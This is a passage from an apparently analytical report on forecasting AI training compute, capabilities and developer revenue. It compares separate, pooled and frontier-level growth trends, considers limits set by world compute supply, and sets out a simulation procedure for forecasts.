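The GPT family allows a rough comparison of separate and pooled rates over the same years. Training compute for its five flagship models up to GPT-4 grew at a fitted rate of 10.9x a year, which the shrinkage rule moved toward an assumed average of 5x. The next flagship, GPT-5, came out 2.4 years after GPT-4 and used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

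| Method | Growth a year | Forecast for GPT-5 (FLOP) | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit | 10.9x | 6 × 10^27 | +2.0 |
| Partial pooling, tau of 0.3 | 6.9x | 2 × 10^27 | +1.5 |
| Partial pooling, tau of 0.1 | 5.3x | 1.1 × 10^27 | +1.2 |
| Average rate | 5x | 1.0 × 10^27 | +1.2 |

Pooling removed up to 0.8 OOM of the error. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the ranking of the first and last rows would change only if GPT-5 had used more than 37 times that amount.

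All four forecasts were still more than ten times too high because OpenAI shifted to reasoning methods, a change that averages of other developers' past growth rates didn't reflect. The frontier forecast stayed accurate over the same period because another company trained a very large model. Unlike a forecast for a single developer, a frontier forecast can stay accurate when that developer changes strategy.

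### Capability forecasts and reasoning models

Reasoning models also affected forecasts of capability. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the frontier on their Rosetta Stone scale using only data available at the start of September 2024, and the result fell slightly short of the following year's models. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and colleagues chose the cut-off as the worst possible moment for a forecast, so the small error suggests that the method would be reasonably accurate in ordinary periods.

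A trend with one break, later fitted to all the data, put the break in April 2024, with capability rising 0.35 units per year before it and 0.69 after. A year after the break, a forecast based on the slower rate would have been 0.34 units too low, or about half a year of progress at the faster rate.

A forecaster who switched to a new trend at every sign of one would often be wrong. In simulations, the detection method that Ho and colleagues used found a doubling of the pace within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

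Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest published test in AI of whether one line forecasts better than several. It compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability. For each measure, it fitted each trend to the first few models, predicted later ones up to a year ahead, then added one observation and repeated. Its main score was the error on predictions up to six months ahead. One version of the test interpolated the results to daily values so that periods with many releases would not dominate.

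Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models had the lowest error on three of the four measures. The reasoning line was higher and rose about two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no external tools, a single line predicted best.

These results favour separate trends, but the grouping depends on hindsight. For two of the measures, the first training window ended by June 2024, when forecasters had no reasoning models to fit. Other curved trends also predicted well, so the gain may come from allowing progress to speed up rather than from the choice of families. For the narrower problem of predicting a larger model that shares a recipe with a smaller one, Sloth's held-out tests favoured shared slopes and separate levels.

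### A test with developers' revenue

Revenue data from two developers can test forecasts that give each its own growth rate. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that, since each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year and OpenAI's 3.4x. If both rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast because growth this fast often slows, and noted that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7x a year since July 2025.

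Anthropic overtook OpenAI when predicted. It earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's Revenue Reportedly Soars Past $65B, Surpassing OpenAI's $40B*), while OpenAI earned $6.7 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Is Public*). A model with the same growth rate for both companies could not have predicted this, because it would have kept Anthropic behind by the same proportion.

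The size of the errors is more informative. The next table starts from two figures in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), $9 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025 and $25 billion for OpenAI in February 2026. It projects each figure forward by seven months. The common rate of 5.8x is the geometric mean of the two companies' rates.

| Annualised revenue | Outcome | Own rate | Common rate |
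|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late July 2026 | $65 billion | $34 billion (−0.28 OOM) | $25 billion (−0.41 OOM) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $50 billion | $51 billion (+0.01 OOM) | $70 billion (+0.15 OOM) |

Using a separate growth rate for each company gave better forecasts for both, though the forecast for Anthropic was still almost 50% too low. Anthropic had grown about 30x a year since December, so pulling its rate toward OpenAI's, or allowing for a slowdown, would have made the forecast worse.

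The outcomes themselves are uncertain. Investors first estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion because they used Anthropic's method of calculation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. If nobody had corrected that figure, the common rate would have appeared to forecast OpenAI's revenue perfectly.

Growth also slowed eventually. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, an annualized rate of about 4.4x. A forecaster who had refitted the trend in July to that year's data alone would have expected much faster growth.

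Because this test covers two companies over seven months, it shows only that a large difference in growth rates can persist long enough to matter. Analysts noticed the pair because Anthropic was growing unusually fast, so we also can't use the test to estimate how often such differences disappear.

### Forecasts for developers have to fit within the world's supply

Forecasting each developer separately can give an impossible total. Epoch AI gives an example in which two leading developers have 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Soon afterwards, they would need more compute than exists to keep growing at the same rate.

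Counting all five leading developers brings the limit closer. The next table extrapolates the central estimates of their growth in 2025, which range from 3.1x for SpaceXAI to 5.7x for Anthropic. It assumes that the world stock was equivalent to 16 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and grows 3x a year.

| End of year | Five developers (millions of H100-equivalents) | World | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
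| 2025 | 6.1 | 16 | 38% |
| 2026 | 27 | 48 | 55% |
| 2027 | 119 | 144 | 82% |
| 2028 | 548 | 432 | 127% |

If the developers all grew at 4.1x a year, the geometric mean of the five rates, they would still reach about 100% by the end of 2028. So either some of these rates have to fall or world supply has to grow faster.

Supply may respond to developers' demand, but Epoch AI calculates that once developers use most of the world's compute, continuing to grow their use 4x a year would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI still concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion in debt for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

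Forecasting shares of supply is a simple way to stay within the limit. In the example with two developers, their compute is initially a quarter of everyone else's combined. Suppose this ratio grows at a constant rate, rather than their share, so that the share can approach 100% but never exceed it. If the rate is chosen to give the same share after one year as constant share growth would, the ratio grows 1.45x a year, and the developers' share after five years is 62% instead of 84%.

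The limit also links the developers' forecast errors. When supply is tight, chips that go to one company are unavailable to the others. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. A forecast that extrapolates both companies separately could count those chips twice. This negative correlation makes the developers' total compute more predictable than each developer's own.

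World computing supply needs its own interval because newly added computing power has grown 2.5x a year only since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly 6x in 2023.

### Combining growth in compute and efficiency

Forecasting effective compute requires forecasting both compute and efficiency, and their growth rates may be related. Suppose one family's compute grows 5x a year and its efficiency 3x, while another's compute grows 3x and its efficiency 10x. Their effective compute grows 15x and 30x a year, a difference of 0.30 OOM per year. If one family had both of the faster rates, the two families' effective compute would grow 50x and 9x a year, a difference of 0.74 OOM per year.

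In general,

variance of effective growth = variance of compute growth + variance of efficiency growth + 2 × covariance,

with all rates in OOM a year. In the example, the standard deviation between the two families is 0.11 for compute and 0.26 for efficiency. Drawing the two rates independently would give 0.28 for effective compute, but the true figure is 0.15. After three years, the independent forecast has a standard deviation of 0.85 OOM instead of 0.45.

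Growth in compute and growth in efficiency could be negatively correlated if scarce compute pushes developers toward efficient methods. Part of the correlation can also come from how analysts measure efficiency. In Ho and colleagues' method, the yearly growth in log efficiency is c / k − f, where c is the yearly gain in capability, k is the capability gained per unit of log effective compute, and f is the yearly growth in log compute. Overestimating f therefore lowers the estimate of efficiency growth by the same amount. These errors cancel when the two rates are added, because log effective compute grows by c / k whatever the value of f. An analyst who draws the two rates independently will therefore overstate the uncertainty in effective compute growth.

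Errors in k don't cancel when estimating growth in effective compute. With c at 0.57, effective compute grows about 30x a year if k is 0.168, 17x if k is 0.20, and 115x if k is 0.12. A forecaster who cares about capability can avoid much of this problem by extrapolating c directly, if compute growth stays close to its past pace.

The correlation might instead be positive if strong engineering drives both rates, and five families are too few to determine its sign. If their estimated correlation were −0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.96 to 0.68. The forecaster should therefore sample the two rates jointly and report how the result changes with the assumed correlation.

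### A procedure for each forecast target

A single simulation can serve all the targets if it draws the developers together. Each run of the simulation has these steps:

1. Draw an average growth rate and a value of tau, then a level and growth rate for each developer's total compute from its partially pooled estimate.
2. For developers that start behind, add a catch-up term that fades as the gap closes.
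3. Add yearly shocks, some shared by all developers and some specific to one.
4. Add newcomers, with starting levels and growth rates based on earlier entrants.
5. Draw world supply and convert the developers' compute into shares of it.
6. Draw the share of each developer's compute that goes into its largest training run.

The forecast for a particular family is the distribution of its results across the runs. When the data cover only a few families, the forecaster should repeat the simulation with several priors for tau and include a chance that the developer changes its strategy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

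To forecast the frontier, the forecaster takes the largest training run in each simulation and summarises those maxima. Using only the developer with the highest median forecast would underestimate the frontier, because some other developer often does better than expected. Suppose five developers start with equally large training runs and grow 5x a year on average. After three years, the largest run is on average 2.2 times as big as a typical one if tau is 0.1, and 5 times as big if tau is 0.2. The simulation should also reproduce past frontier growth when it starts from an earlier date. If it doesn't, the direct frontier trend of 4–5x a year is the safer forecast for the next year or two.

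To forecast the total number of models, it is better to start from the supply of compute and divide it among them. Kumar and Manning did this to forecast how many models will exceed regulatory thresholds. They projected that total AI compute would grow by a median of 4.1x a year, based on a subjective weighting of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x. They then allocated 30–40% of that compute to training released models and drew the largest model's share of this training compute from a range of 5% to 50%. In their historical data, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of recorded training compute in 2020, and Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15% that year. Finally, they added simulated models to each size range until the compute allotted to that range ran out.

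Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 AI models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Their median for the end of 2026 is 24, not far from the 30 or so that Epoch AI gets by extrapolating current trends. When they applied their method to 2020–2023, the 90% intervals contained all 24 historical counts. But they had fitted the forecasting model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this tests its consistency more than its ability to forecast. Four of the counts were also zeros that it predicted with no uncertainty.

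For a family that doesn't exist yet, the forecast depends on the spread between families. Suppose five developers' growth rates average 5x a year, the standard deviation between families (tau) is 0.2 OOM, and each developer's rate has a standard error of 0.15 OOM. The 90% interval is about 3.3x to 7.6x a year for the average, but about 2.1x to 12x for a newcomer. The starting level needs a wide range too, because a newcomer can begin far behind or, like xAI, train the largest known model within about two years. Once the newcomer has released a model, the forecast can use its actual level instead of an assumed one. After the second model, it can also start to use the newcomer's own growth rate.
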